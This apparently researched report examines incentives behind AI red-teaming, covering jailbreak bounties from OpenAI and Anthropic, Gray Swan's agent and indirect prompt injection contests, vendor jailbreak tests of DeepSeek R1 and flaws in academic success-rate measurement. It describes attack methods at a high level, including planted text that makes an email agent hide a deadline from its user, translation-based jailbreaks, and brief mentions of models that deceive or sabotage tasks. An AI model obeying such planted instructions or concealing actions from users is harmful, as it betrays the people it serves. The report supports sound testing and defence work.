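OpenAI and Anthropic both pay far more for a universal jailbreak on biological questions than OpenAI's safety bounty pays for any flaw. OpenAI's first such programme, which began in July 2025, offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got answers to ten forbidden questions about biology and chemistry, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts (OpenAI's *Bio bug bounty* (2025)). The company repeated the offer for GPT-5 that autumn. In April 2026 it cut the questions to five for GPT-5.5 but kept the $25,000 prize (OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026)).

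Each of these rounds lasted a few weeks or months and promised the full prize only to the first winner. A tester could spend weeks on a working jailbreak and receive a smaller award, or none, because someone else had sent one in the day before. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the rounds into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. A permanent programme suits the problem better because developers release new models every few months and each one needs testing.

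OpenAI has good reason to keep working jailbreaks for biological weapons secret. But its confidentiality agreement also bars testers from saying that they succeeded, so they gain almost none of the reputation that motivates many bounty hunters, leaving only the money. The public also can't learn from testers how often OpenAI's safeguards fail.

Anthropic has published much more about its tests. Its first programme for universal jailbreaks, announced in August 2024, offered up to $15,000. Participants attacked a prototype of its constitutional classifiers, filters that check a model's inputs and outputs against written rules about permitted content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that 800 people applied, Anthropic invited 405 and about 183 took an active part. To earn the full reward, a participant had to find one jailbreak that would get detailed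 answers to ten questions about CBRN weapons. Anthropic offered smaller payments for fewer answers.

The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours testing and sent in 113 reports. None of the reports included answers to all ten questions, even though Anthropic required only half the detail that an unfiltered model would give. Anthropic paid out $95,000, nearly all of it for partial successes. That is about $20 per hour, or $13 to $29 given the uncertainty in the hours, which is poor pay for an experienced security tester.

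The best reports also show the problem that Holmström and Milgrom described. Anthropic used a language model to grade the answers, with points for each expected piece of information. Participants with high scores had mostly found ways to collect points from the grader, a sensible response to the reward, and many of their answers would have been much less useful to a weapon-maker than one would expect from the scores. A company that pays by score therefore needs people to read the winning entries.

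This prototype was impractical because it refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic. In February 2025 Anthropic put a more practical version online for a week and let anyone attack it, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. On the third day it announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. None got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four did in the last two, one of them (a team of two) with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total and published their names.

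The open crowd succeeded in fewer hours than the approved group, but this doesn't establish that open crowds are better, because the crowd faced a more lenient filter and different questions, and its participants immediately saw an automatic score for each attempt. The prizes may have helped too, though nobody can separate their effect from that of a few more days of practice. The demonstration shows that a company can run an open contest on dangerous questions and still credit the winners by name.

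In May 2025 Anthropic made its bounty invitation-only again and raised the maximum to $25,000 (Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025)). Later campaigns paid up to $35,000. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report tests of a newer filter that refused only 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious weakness, a jailbreak that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Testers had found nearly four times as many serious weaknesses per attempt in an earlier generation of the filters.

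Besides a list of flaws, a bounty like this gives the company a measure of how much effort it takes to break each version of a safeguard, but only a rough one. If every hour of testing had the same chance of success, finding nothing in 1,736 hours would still be compatible with a true rate as high as one universal jailbreak about every 580 hours (at the usual 95 percent confidence level). A determined attacker working full-time could put in that many hours in under four months.

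These programmes are also easiest to afford for companies whose models are already well protected, which need them least. A developer can promise $35,000 for a universal jailbreak if it expects to pay once or twice a year. The same offer for a model like Grok 4.5, which FAR.AI jailbroke for under $300, would attract many claims. The company could limit its losses by paying only for the first report of each method. Even then, a bounty on an unprotected model makes little sense, because the developer already knows the main thing that finders would report.

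### Why companies leave flaws out

Piao and colleagues counted the reasons companies gave for excluding AI flaws. Eight companies wanted evidence of real impact, and seven said the supposed attack was just the model behaving as expected. Five objected that the flaw couldn't be reproduced, four considered the risk low, and two said they had no way to patch it.

Since 2023, OpenAI has cited the lack of a patch as a reason not to pay for some flaws. Its safety bounty still accepts unlisted flaws only if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". This makes sense for some flaws. A company that already knows its model sometimes invents facts learns very little from one more example, and paying for each would be expensive without making the model more truthful.

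The argument is weaker for jailbreaks. OpenAI excludes them from its safety bounty but pays $50,000 for them in its biology programme, so it evidently can use reports of the most dangerous ones. Developers can use such reports to retrain filters like Anthropic's on new attacks. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the latest version of its filter adds roughly 1 percent to computation. Filters don't fix the model's underlying weakness, but they can still block attacks that exploit it.

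Google gives a different reason for excluding jailbreaks: a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". This comes from conventional security, where someone who breaks into their own account harms nobody else. The reasoning works well when a user tricks a chatbot into swearing. But if the user gets usable help with a weapon, people outside the session can be harmed. The Effective Altruism Forum post argues that every developer should at least pay for jailbreaks that give substantial help with such weapons or with cyberattacks, and Google's reason doesn't apply to those jailbreaks.

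Google also says that fully preventing jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible". That is probably true, but conventional software will never be free of bugs either, and Google has paid people for reporting those since 2010.

Companies that require measurable impact have a more defensible policy. Asana, which makes project management software, excludes flaws with "no measurable security impact". Amazon considers hallucinations a matter of responsible use, with no clear effect on security for a reviewer to check. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that produce rude language or facts that anyone could find with a search engine. Without such rules, reviewers would have to read many reports of chatbots being rude.

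Some harms are visible only across many answers. A model that gives the same wrong dose of a medicine in one of every fifty answers is a danger to patients, but any single wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake. A finder would need to ask the question hundreds of times to show the pattern, and most companies would still class it as a hallucination and pay nothing. In the survey, one company explicitly accepted hallucinations and six did not.

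Skyscanner, a travel search company, described some problems as "acceptable behavior from LLM models". In support of this view, Piao and colleagues point out that nobody expects a spelling checker to refuse to correct an abusive letter, so perhaps the public expects more of AI than of older tools. The comparison doesn't help the large AI developers much, because they train their models to refuse certain requests and advertise the results. If a customer gets a forbidden answer, the product hasn't done what its maker said it would.

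Still, a flaw can deserve a company's attention without deserving a bounty. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies track reports of toxic or false content through a separate channel and share data with researchers, but they don't argue that companies should pay for these reports. Eight of the companies they studied, including OpenAI at the time, already sent finders to an unpaid form or address. An unpaid channel costs little, but it relies on goodwill, and finders who have a choice will usually look for other flaws.

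### OpenAI's 50 percent rule

Under the rules of OpenAI's safety bounty, a text that hijacks another person's agent must work "at least 50% of the time" to qualify. This threshold is based only on the success rate, but the expected number of hijacks also depends on how many runs encounter the text. A planted text that succeeds in one run in 1,000 falls far short of the threshold, yet it would cause about 1,000 hijacks if agents came across it in a million runs. A text that works half the time but reaches only 200 runs would qualify, though it would cause only about 100.

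Requiring hijacks to work reliably lets reviewers check reports quickly. If a hijack works half the time, the chance that ten tries all fail is about one in 1,000. If it works one time in 1,000, a reviewer needs about 3,000 tries for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Engineers face the same problem when they test a repair. After five clean runs they can be fairly sure they have fixed the common hijack, but for the rare one they need about 3,000. A company already struggling with automated reports has good reason to avoid this extra testing.

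The rule may also be less strict in practice. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post, the programme's detailed terms accept "partial or probabilistic exploits" with a high impact if the finder proves the result isn't a fluke. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention this exception, so a finder who has read only the announcement may never report such an exploit.

Using the exception would be expensive. To record ten hijacks at a rate of one in 1,000, the finder needs about 10,000 runs, and the true rate could still be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. If each run costs 20 cents (an invented figure), the evidence costs $2,000, eight times the programme's recent average award. The finder also risks account suspension for sending thousands of attacks. OpenAI could run the same test for much less because it owns the computers and can see whether similar failures have already happened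 to its users.

The forum post argues that 50 percent is far too high and suggests that a single case might be enough, because a terrorist group needs only one successful jailbreak. This goes too far for jailbreaks, since a real weapons project would need more than one lucky answer. The argument is stronger for agents, because a single hijack can forward someone's private email to a stranger.

An attacker who plants text to hijack an agent has an incentive to keep improving it, so a hijack that works once in 1,000 runs may not stay that rare. A finder can also improve the text before submitting it, so the rule probably excludes fewer deliberate attacks than the arithmetic suggests. The rule would be much harder to get around for failures that involve no attacker. If an agent deletes the wrong files in one job out of 1,000, nobody is trying to make that happen more often, and a finder can't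 easily raise the rate without changing the problem.

OpenAI doesn't formally apply the 50 percent figure to such accidents. For other harmful actions by its agents, it asks that reports show "plausible and material harm". But it reserves the top reward for consistently reproducible problems, so someone who finds a rare accident depends on the reviewer's generosity. A salary, a grant or a security firm's prize contest would be a better way to get paid for studying rare failures.

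### Bounty scopes and recorded harm

Piao and colleagues also checked whether companies accept reports about the kinds of harm that occur in practice. They matched companies in their sample to 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures drawn largely from news reports. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26 percent of these incidents and misinformation another 15 percent, but only about 5 percent of the companies accepted reports about such content. Model theft and adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) accounted for less than 10 percent of incidents, but several large companies gave them a lot of attention in their policies.

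OpenAI appeared in about a quarter of the misinformation cases. At the time, its policy put this kind of problem "strictly out of scope".

Academic security researchers had similar priorities to the companies. Adversarial examples, data poisoning and model extraction together accounted for more than half of the AI papers at four security conferences between 2020 and 2024. Companies often followed the academics after a long delay. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no company stated that it accepted such reports until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. There was hardly any delay with prompt injection. Asana was already inviting reports of it in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Tripadvisor, the first company to mention AI in its policy, excluded it in 2018.

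The comparison has serious weaknesses, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Journalists are more likely to notice a chatbot that insults people than a data leak that a company quietly repairs, and nobody may notice a skilled attacker. The choice of conferences also partly determines the result, because researchers who study discrimination usually publish elsewhere. A company may also be working hard to reduce toxic content through its own testing and filters, which would not appear in a policy for outside finders.

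If bounties work, they should reduce the number of incidents caused by the flaws they cover, so incident counts can't show whether a category with generous rewards and few incidents is a success or a waste of money. The counts also give a single offensive picture the same weight as the theft of a million people's records.

The study shows that bounties don't cover many of the harms people report most often, but it doesn't show that companies would prevent more harm by paying for reports of them. Its method would also make the biology bounties look pointless, because a database of past incidents can't measure the risk of a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet.

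## What do commercial red-team firms sell, and what do they publicise?

AI developers can hire commercial red-team firms to look for flaws, including those their bounties exclude. The firms also sell testing tools and filters to companies that deploy AI, and run contests in which outsiders compete for prizes. They rarely publicise what they find under contract, because the client usually controls the findings. Most of their publicity comes from contests and from unsolicited tests of well-known models.

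Gray Swan, a company in Pittsburgh, is in all three businesses. The table shows the usual arrangements, though individual contracts differ.

| Business | Who pays | Who chooses the target | Who controls the findings | What the firm can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract testing | An AI developer | The developer | The developer | What the contract allows, often nothing |
| Tools and filters | Companies that deploy AI | Each customer, for its own application | The customer | Its own research on other companies' models |
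| Sponsored contests | Developers and sometimes governments | The organiser, with the sponsors | The organiser and its partners | Overall results and selected attacks |

### Testing under contract

A firm on contract is paid even if its search fails or the client rejects its report, whereas a bounty hunter would earn nothing. The firm can therefore spend weeks looking for a rare failure if the client wants it to.

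Gray Swan helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release. For some of this work it runs private contests, in which vetted testers sign nondisclosure agreements and sometimes attack models without their safeguards, according to Kahn. Models in its public contests always have their safeguards on. Secrecy is easier to justify in the private contests because a leaked method for getting dangerous help from an unprotected model could be useful to someone who has stolen such a model.

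Gray Swan's sales page, *Test Safety at Scale*, offers developers documented flaws, with steps to reproduce them and a severity rating for each. Gray Swan says developers can also cite the results in regulatory submissions and in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. A developer that wants to reassure a regulator would prefer a short list of flaws, even though a long one is more useful for repairing its model.

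On 2 November 2026, OpenAI said that researchers from the company Cathedral would join its next internal "security sprint" and use OpenAI's own models to attack its defences. On 6 November, it announced that Hacktron, the small firm that had used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI, would test the connections between OpenAI's systems and outside services (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026)). SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI had earlier hired SpecterOps to attack its corporate, cloud and production systems continuously. All three arrangements mainly concern conventional vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems, which OpenAI also favours in its bounties.

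Cathedral is an unusual choice for OpenAI. Four former staff members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency founded the company, which has raised $160 million at a valuation of $1.4 billion. It plans to sell the government defensive and offensive cyber operations, according to The Next Web's *Four former DOGE staffers raised $160 million at a $1.4 billion valuation*. A company that sells attacks could profit from knowing about unfixed flaws, so OpenAI needs a contract requiring Cathedral to report everything it finds and use none of it elsewhere. There is no evidence that Cathedral has withheld anything.

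### Tools and filters for companies that use AI

A bank that puts a chatbot on its website can buy a tool that runs thousands of automated attacks on it and lists the ones that work. It can also buy a filter that enforces the bank's own rules. Gray Swan announces on its *Latest News* page that its filter now works inside Bifrost, a gateway through which companies send requests to AI models.

These customers have trouble judging what they've bought, because a filter doesn't record the attacks it misses. In August 2026, Gray Swan published a guide to "AI security snake oil", which criticises vendors that present coverage of a security framework as protection. Gray Swan competes with some of those vendors, but it is right that a product can test for every risk in a framework and still stop few real attacks.

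*GreyZone* (2026) compares the effectiveness, coverage and cost of four automated red-teaming services on 46 scenarios. Each scenario is built around a real agent application and includes a security policy and an attack that would break it. In three case studies of one service, Promptfoo, the researchers also checked the agent's actions for evidence that the policy violation had happened. A buyer could use such checks to spot a tool that raises false alarms. The comparison covers only software, and a firm's human testers may be much better or worse than its tools.

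### Gray Swan's contests

Gray Swan held its first contest in September and October 2024. By Gray Swan's count, 631 people attacked 25 models for $40,000 in prizes.

The next large contest, in March and April 2025, targeted agents instead of chatbots. The UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind put up $171,800. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models, in 44 simulated situations such as handling medical records or shopping for a customer. They made the agents break their rules more than 62,000 times (*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025)). AI systems judged the entries, and contestants could appeal to experts from the British and American government institutes.

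Prize money averaged about $2.80 per success and $86 per contestant, less than the $100 minimum payout. Most contestants must therefore have taken part for practice, reputation or fun, like many of the bounty hunters in Sridhar and Ng's study. Some were also looking for work. The ten contestants with the most successes could get a fast-tracked job interview at Gray Swan or the UK institute, according to Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*. Gray Swan also promises, in *Proving Ground*, that its weekly practice contest will give people a track record that gets them hired for paid testing.

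The way Gray Swan divided the prize money affected what contestants looked for. Half of it, $86,000, went to those who broke the most behaviours, and another $45,000 was to be shared among all successes. A success counted once for each combination of contestant, model and behaviour, so someone with one text that worked on almost every model and behaviour could collect many times, while a second, different attack on the same pair earned nothing extra. These rules mostly rewarded breadth, although Gray Swan tells customers that its contestants have an incentive "to find what's new, not re-run what's known".

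Gray Swan also set aside $10,000 for over-refusals, cases in which an agent refused a harmless request. This is a sensible response to the problem Holmström and Milgrom described. If a contest pays only for successful attacks, a developer can do well with a model that refuses nearly everything.

A later contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, concentrated on planted text. Its $40,000 in prizes attracted 464 people, who made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. To succeed, they usually had to make the agent do something harmful and also hide it from the user. In one scenario, an email assistant marked a message about an important deadline as read and left it out of its summary. These results come from Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

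The same data show that one discovery can produce many successes. A single contestant submitted 63 nearly identical texts that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. These texts are useful because they reveal a transferable flaw, but developers should expect the total of 8,648 successes to reflect far fewer separate problems.

In this contest, the number of successes against each model also rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. One likely reason is that contestants could reuse a working method in new scenarios. In the bug bounties that Maillart and colleagues studied, by contrast, discoveries slowed as a programme aged.

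Gray Swan has since repeated the contest several times and held the largest one in October and November 2026, with $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. New scenarios came out each week until 2 November. Contestants attacked models inside the software that companies use to run them as agents, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection's model, Beam, was one of the targets. The company describes its sponsorship in the report as support for "the safety ecosystem", so a sponsor can get publicity from a contest before anyone knows how its model performed.

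### Who receives the attacks

Under Gray Swan's mid-2025 terms, contestants give the company and its partners a permanent right to use and share their entries for any purpose. They may not discuss their jailbreaks until Gray Swan has awarded the prizes. For the spring 2025 contest, the company extended this ban to 30 days after the contest ended. These rules are much less restrictive than those of OpenAI's biology bounty, where testers may not even say that they succeeded.

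The terms would let Gray Swan use contestants' attacks to improve its own filters. In 2025 the company told entrants that it does not train its defences on their attacks and that entrants would be helping the developers directly, though contestants have to trust the company on this.

After the prompt injection contest, each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on freely downloadable ones. The British and American government institutes received everything. The public got the testing software and 95 attacks on Qwen, a Chinese model, none of which had worked on any closed commercial model. Dziemian and colleagues offer to run the fuller set on request. Withholding attacks that still work protects users but prevents outside researchers from checking most of the results themselves.

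Microsoft researchers, by contrast, ran a contest on prompt injection in a simulated email assistant and released the attacks as a public dataset (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025, *LLMail-Inject*). Successful contestants are among the paper's authors, a form of credit that matters to anyone with an academic career. Publishing the attacks was less risky because the target was built for the contest.

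### A smaller pool of able testers

Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack leading models. In 2024, attackers could usually break even the best-protected models within about a day, and the top contestant was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at persuading models. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill, because the tester must set up websites, files or messages for it to read.

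The company's own numbers partly support him. The 2024 contest and the one on prompt injection each offered $40,000, but the number of contestants fell from 631 to 464. The second contest had different tasks and required contestants to hide the attack, so the difficulty may have discouraged people who could still do well in an easier contest. Membership of the company's online community has stayed at around 15,000, which Fredrikson credits to its efforts to keep people interested. Gray Swan also advertises a network of more than 23,000 researchers, but a buyer should care more about how many of them can break a current model. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on their results.

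Fredrikson has an interest in saying good testers are rare, since he sells access to them. He also thinks an undergraduate with no technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience. If he is right, bigger prizes and better training could enlarge the pool of good testers within a year or two. The platform's new version includes beginners' challenges and certificates for that purpose.

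### What a success rate measures

Security firms like to publish the percentage of attacks that succeeded, but a single contest can produce very different percentages depending on what is counted. In the spring 2025 contest, about 3.4 percent of attempts succeeded. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives an average of 12.7 percent because it counts by session instead of by attempt. Contestants also got every model to perform every forbidden behaviour at least once, so the paper can report a rate of 100 percent.

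The gap is even wider for Claude Opus 4.5, which did best in the prompt injection contest. Only 0.5 percent of attempts on it succeeded, counting contestants' early failures, but with about 12,000 tries the crowd got it to misbehave at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35 percent. When the researchers tried attacks on Opus that had already worked on at least one model, 2.5 percent succeeded.

Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, announced the results on Gray Swan's website with the line "no model came out clean". That is true, but a customer choosing between models would first want to know that the least robust, Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed 17 times as often per attempt as Opus. The paper, of which Dziemian is the lead author, is much more careful. It warns against treating the rates as measures of security in real use, because contestants could see the whole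 conversation and knew exactly which harmful action to aim for, while a real attacker would have to guess much of this.

The ranking of the models is more reliable than the rates. Contestants didn't know which model they were attacking, most models faced a similar number of people, and the order stayed largely the same throughout. However, the organisers turned off extended reasoning for most models but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the conditions weren't identical. NIST, the US standards agency, calls such contests a unique way to assess how secure AI systems are under attack.

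Contests also count attacks that work only some of the time. Many successful attacks failed when the researchers reran them on the same models, and OpenAI's safety bounty would reject some of these under its 50 percent rule. Contests are therefore a better place to report unreliable attacks, although they still offer no prize for finding an agent that misbehaves without an attacker.

A vendor that builds its own targets has even more control over the result. In March 2025 the security company Pangea invited people to get past its filters in three virtual rooms of increasing difficulty. More than 800 people made nearly 330,000 attempts. BetaNews' *GenAI vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reported that one in ten attempts got past basic safeguards. If Pangea had made the first room harder, the figure would have been lower, even though the AI products companies were using would have been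 no more secure.

### DeepSeek R1 and other launch-week tests

The best-known vendor test of this kind concerns DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose low cost made American technology shares fall in January 2025. Eleven days after the model's release, the network equipment company Cisco published a test it had run with researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. They took 50 harmful requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection covering subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation, and used an automated method to jailbreak the model. R1 blocked none of the requests. Cisco said the test cost less than $50.

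The table shows Cisco's results for R1 and five other models. The last column gives the 95 percent confidence interval for a sample of 50, which accounts only for random sampling error.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 93–100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 96% | 86–100% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 86% | 73–94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 64% | 49–77% |
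| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 36% | 23–51% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 26% | 15–40% |

Fifty requests are enough to show that R1 was far easier to jailbreak than o1-preview, but too few to separate it from Meta's Llama. R1 blocked none of them and Llama blocked two. R1's 100 percent failure rate made it look uniquely unsafe, although Llama, an American model that companies had been downloading for six months, did about as badly.

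The test also doesn't show how much harm R1 could do. An answer can count as harmful even if it is inaccurate or gives a criminal nothing more than a search engine would. And testing a model by itself doesn't measure the safety of a product with filters around it, though this objection is weaker for R1 than for most models, since anyone can download it and run it without filters.

Cisco had a commercial interest in the result. In 2024 it had bought Robust Intelligence, whose researchers ran the test, and two weeks before publishing the result it had announced a product to protect companies' AI systems. The requests were public and the test was cheap, so a sceptic could have repeated it. Cisco's commercial interest is therefore less likely to have distorted the numbers than to have influenced which model it tested, when it published and which number it put first.

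Two other security firms, NeuralTrust and SPLX, moved even faster, both announcing within about a day of GPT-5's release in August 2025 that they had got past its safeguards. Journalists are most interested in a model during its first week, so a small test published then gets more attention than a thorough one a month later. A quick test can still be useful, because customers are making decisions that week too. But a firm that finds nothing alarming has much less reason to publicise the result, and nobody knows how many such tests go unpublished.

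### Who is buying the testers

Large security companies have bought several of these firms. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence, and in 2025 Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, Check Point bought Lakera and CrowdStrike bought Pangea. The buyers already sell security products to thousands of companies and can add AI testing to what they offer. They may also continue to seek publicity. In August 2026 CrowdStrike launched an online game with $100,000 in prizes, in which players try to manipulate AI agents (CrowdStrike's *Agents of Chaos* (2026)).

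AI developers are also buying security companies. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would acquire Promptfoo, one of the services in the GreyZone comparison. The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business* reported that OpenAI has also held early discussions about buying Trail of Bits, which looks for and repairs security flaws in open-source software. The article describes OpenAI as trying to build a substantial cybersecurity business.

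When an AI developer buys a red-team firm, more changes than when a security company buys one. Anthropic would probably hesitate to show an unreleased model to a firm that OpenAI owns, and readers would have reason to distrust that firm's published tests of Claude. The staff might do excellent work inside OpenAI, with better access than they had as contractors. But a firm that works with several developers can more easily notice flaws that their models share, and each purchase by a developer leaves one fewer firm able to do this.

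Some testing firms also depend on developers as suppliers. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a programme that puts its cybersecurity models into the products and services of approved security companies. The partners get tools that many of their competitors lack, and they could lose that advantage if they embarrass OpenAI, even when OpenAI isn't the client.

### Can clients trust the results?

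A developer that hires a testing firm chooses the scope, controls the report and decides whether to hire the firm again. The firm therefore has an incentive to find enough flaws to justify its fee, but none so serious that the developer has to delay a launch. Firms that sell filters have the opposite incentive when they publish, because frightening results help sales. A company like Gray Swan has both incentives, and they don't cancel out, because one affects its private reports and the other its public ones.

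The usual reply is that testing firms depend on repeat business and reputation. A client can try to reproduce any reported flaw and will soon notice if a firm exaggerates. If the firm misses an easy jailbreak, someone may post it on X in launch week, and the client will ask why it paid for the test. On this view, a developer that really wants to find its flaws has strong reason to keep the most accurate firm.

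Gray Swan's contests partly support this reply. In March 2026 it published results in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came last, and seven months later Google DeepMind helped pay for Gray Swan's largest contest. Amazon helped design the scenarios for the earlier contest, and one of its models failed against 51 percent of the attacks in the reruns. These companies evidently tolerate the publication of poor results, at least when their competitors' models also fail and the model is no longer their newest.

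Reputation works less well when a firm reports finding nothing. A client can check a reported flaw in minutes, but it can't tell whether a clean report means a safe model or a careless test unless it knows who did the testing, for how long and with what access. If the firm misses an easy jailbreak, someone will probably find it after launch, but a model that occasionally sabotages its work might go unnoticed for years, and by then nobody would blame the firm. A client that mainly wants to reassure a regulator may also be content with a clean report, which is one reason some reformers want someone other than the developer to choose the tester.

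There is very little direct evidence on either side. Outsiders would need to compare what firms told their clients before launch with what other people found afterwards, and contract secrecy prevents this. Public contests can't fill the gap, because a firm that reports honestly in public may still soften a private report.

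## What do academics and independent testers gain from publishing flaws?

Academics and independent testers can usually publish what they find, unlike testers on contract, and publication is most of their reward. A paper at a respected conference helps a doctoral student get a job, and a jailbreak posted on the day of a model's release can bring an independent tester thousands of readers. Neither needs a company to accept the flaw as valid, so both could in principle study the failures that bounties exclude. But the need to satisfy reviewers or interest readers affects which flaws they choose.

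### What earns academic credit

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people, 15 of them doctoral students, who build or reuse collections of prompts for testing language models. One interviewee trained in machine learning didn't much like research on rewording prompts because it "does not contribute much in terms of technology". A reviewer who shared this view would prefer a clever new algorithm that exposes a minor failure to a dull method that exposes a serious one.

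Reviewers also want to see how a new attack compares with earlier ones. Ten of the 22 interviewees reused existing collections of prompts, and one chose his because earlier papers had used it and he wanted a fair comparison. That is a good scientific reason, but anyone who reuses a collection also adopts its creators' idea of what counts as harm. Nineteen interviewees studied exchanges of one message and one reply. These are easy to run and score, but they can't show whether a model gives way after a long conversation or an agent goes wrong halfway through a task.

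The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of forbidden requests for which it gets an answer. A high rate makes a paper look important, but the rate depends heavily on who or what judges the answers. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight known attacks on three models, using 50 requests from AdvBench, a 2023 collection. They scored the results in three ways. The most lenient method counted any reply as a success unless it contained a phrase from a list of refusals. A stricter method used another language model to judge whether the reply was specific and convincing.

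One attack translates the request into a language that is rare in training data, such as Zulu or Hmong. Of the eight attacks, it had the highest success rate under the lenient scoring method, 96 percent, and the lowest under the strict one, 2.7 percent. When the researchers read the 50 replies selected from one model, they found that 31 had only translated the request back into English. Nobody has shown that authors deliberately pick lenient judges, but if papers with high success rates are more likely to be published, lenient judges could become common in published work without anyone intending it.

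A paper also looks stronger if its attack works on several models, which favours models that are cheap to test. Small downloadable models cost little to run and don't change from year to year, and no company can suspend a researcher's account for attacking them. Two of the three models in Nguyen and colleagues' study, Llama 2 and Vicuna, date from 2023. They were a reasonable choice for a study of measurement, since many earlier papers used them, but publishing a new jailbreak for Llama 2 protects very few people in 2026.

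### Why misaligned behaviour is harder to study

The table compares a typical jailbreak study with a study of whether a leading model deceives people or sabotages its work.

| | Jailbreak study | Study of misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed | A forbidden answer | A record of what the model did, and an argument about what its developer intended |
| Usual test | One message and one reply | An agent working through a long task |
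| Access | The public interface | Sometimes the public interface, but often the model's internals or training data |
| Repetition | A few attempts per request | Thousands of runs if the failure is rare |

Some flaws can be much more expensive to document than others. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, an attack that repeatedly rewords a request could use up to 25 replies per request from each model, or 3,750 for all 50 requests and three models. A small team could collect that many short replies in days and write the paper within weeks. Recording about ten cases of a one-in-1,000 failure in a long agent task would take about 10,000 runs, which would cost $20,000 at $2 each (an invented figure).

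Even researchers with funding often can't get the access they need. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explains that rigorous work often requires a model's internal representations, a version from before safety training and a copy that won't change during the study. Companies with closed models rarely provide these. Finding out how a model learned to misbehave may also require training it again with different data, and one training run can cost millions of dollars, according to *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). That estimate comes from a discussion of poisoned training data, but studying how a leading model learned to deceive would cost as much.

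An academic can avoid most of these drawbacks by training a small downloadable model to deceive and then examining it. The result may be valuable, but it does not show whether a large commercial model behaves the same way.

Fear may also lead researchers to choose milder subjects. Longpre and colleagues report that some choose less dangerous attacks because they don't know how companies or other researchers will react, and a banned account can end a project. This evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so it can't show how common the problem is. The interviews by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues can't show this either, because they recruited people who already worked on red-teaming prompts and would have missed anyone who wanted to study deception but gave up.

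### Can readers trust the success rates?

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparisons between published success rates often mean very little. They liken the problem to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, which nobody would accept. Jailbreak papers can make a similar mistake when they give one attack many attempts at each request and another only one.

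Nguyen and colleagues show how much this can matter. On Vicuna, the attack that rewords requests beat one that hides them in a science-fiction story by 32 percentage points. When they limited both attacks to five replies per request, which also meant cutting the rewording attack from five parallel searches to one, the rewording attack lost by 50 points. In another test, they sent Llama 2 the 50 requests without any attack, and it refused all of them on the first try. After 100 tries at each, all 50 counted as successes under the lenient method and half did under the strict one. An author could therefore report a high success rate for an attack that only repeats the request.

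The choice of judge can distort a single ranking. According to *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), apparent progress from one study to the next can also depend substantially on the judge. Reporting only the best version of an attack can hide part of the danger too. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that, for two kinds of attack and three models, all versions of an attack together covered between 18 and 33 percentage points more than the best single version. A developer who blocked only the reported version would still be vulnerable to others.

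*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) is the broadest count of such problems. Fifteen researchers reviewed all 72 papers centred on language models that appeared at eight leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. A little over half concerned the security or safety of the models, and the rest used models for jobs such as finding bugs. Two reviewers checked each paper for nine pitfalls, and every paper had at least one. About 74 percent didn't identify the exact model version, and 47 percent at least partly extended their conclusions to models they hadn't tested. The papers discussed only 16 percent of their pitfalls.

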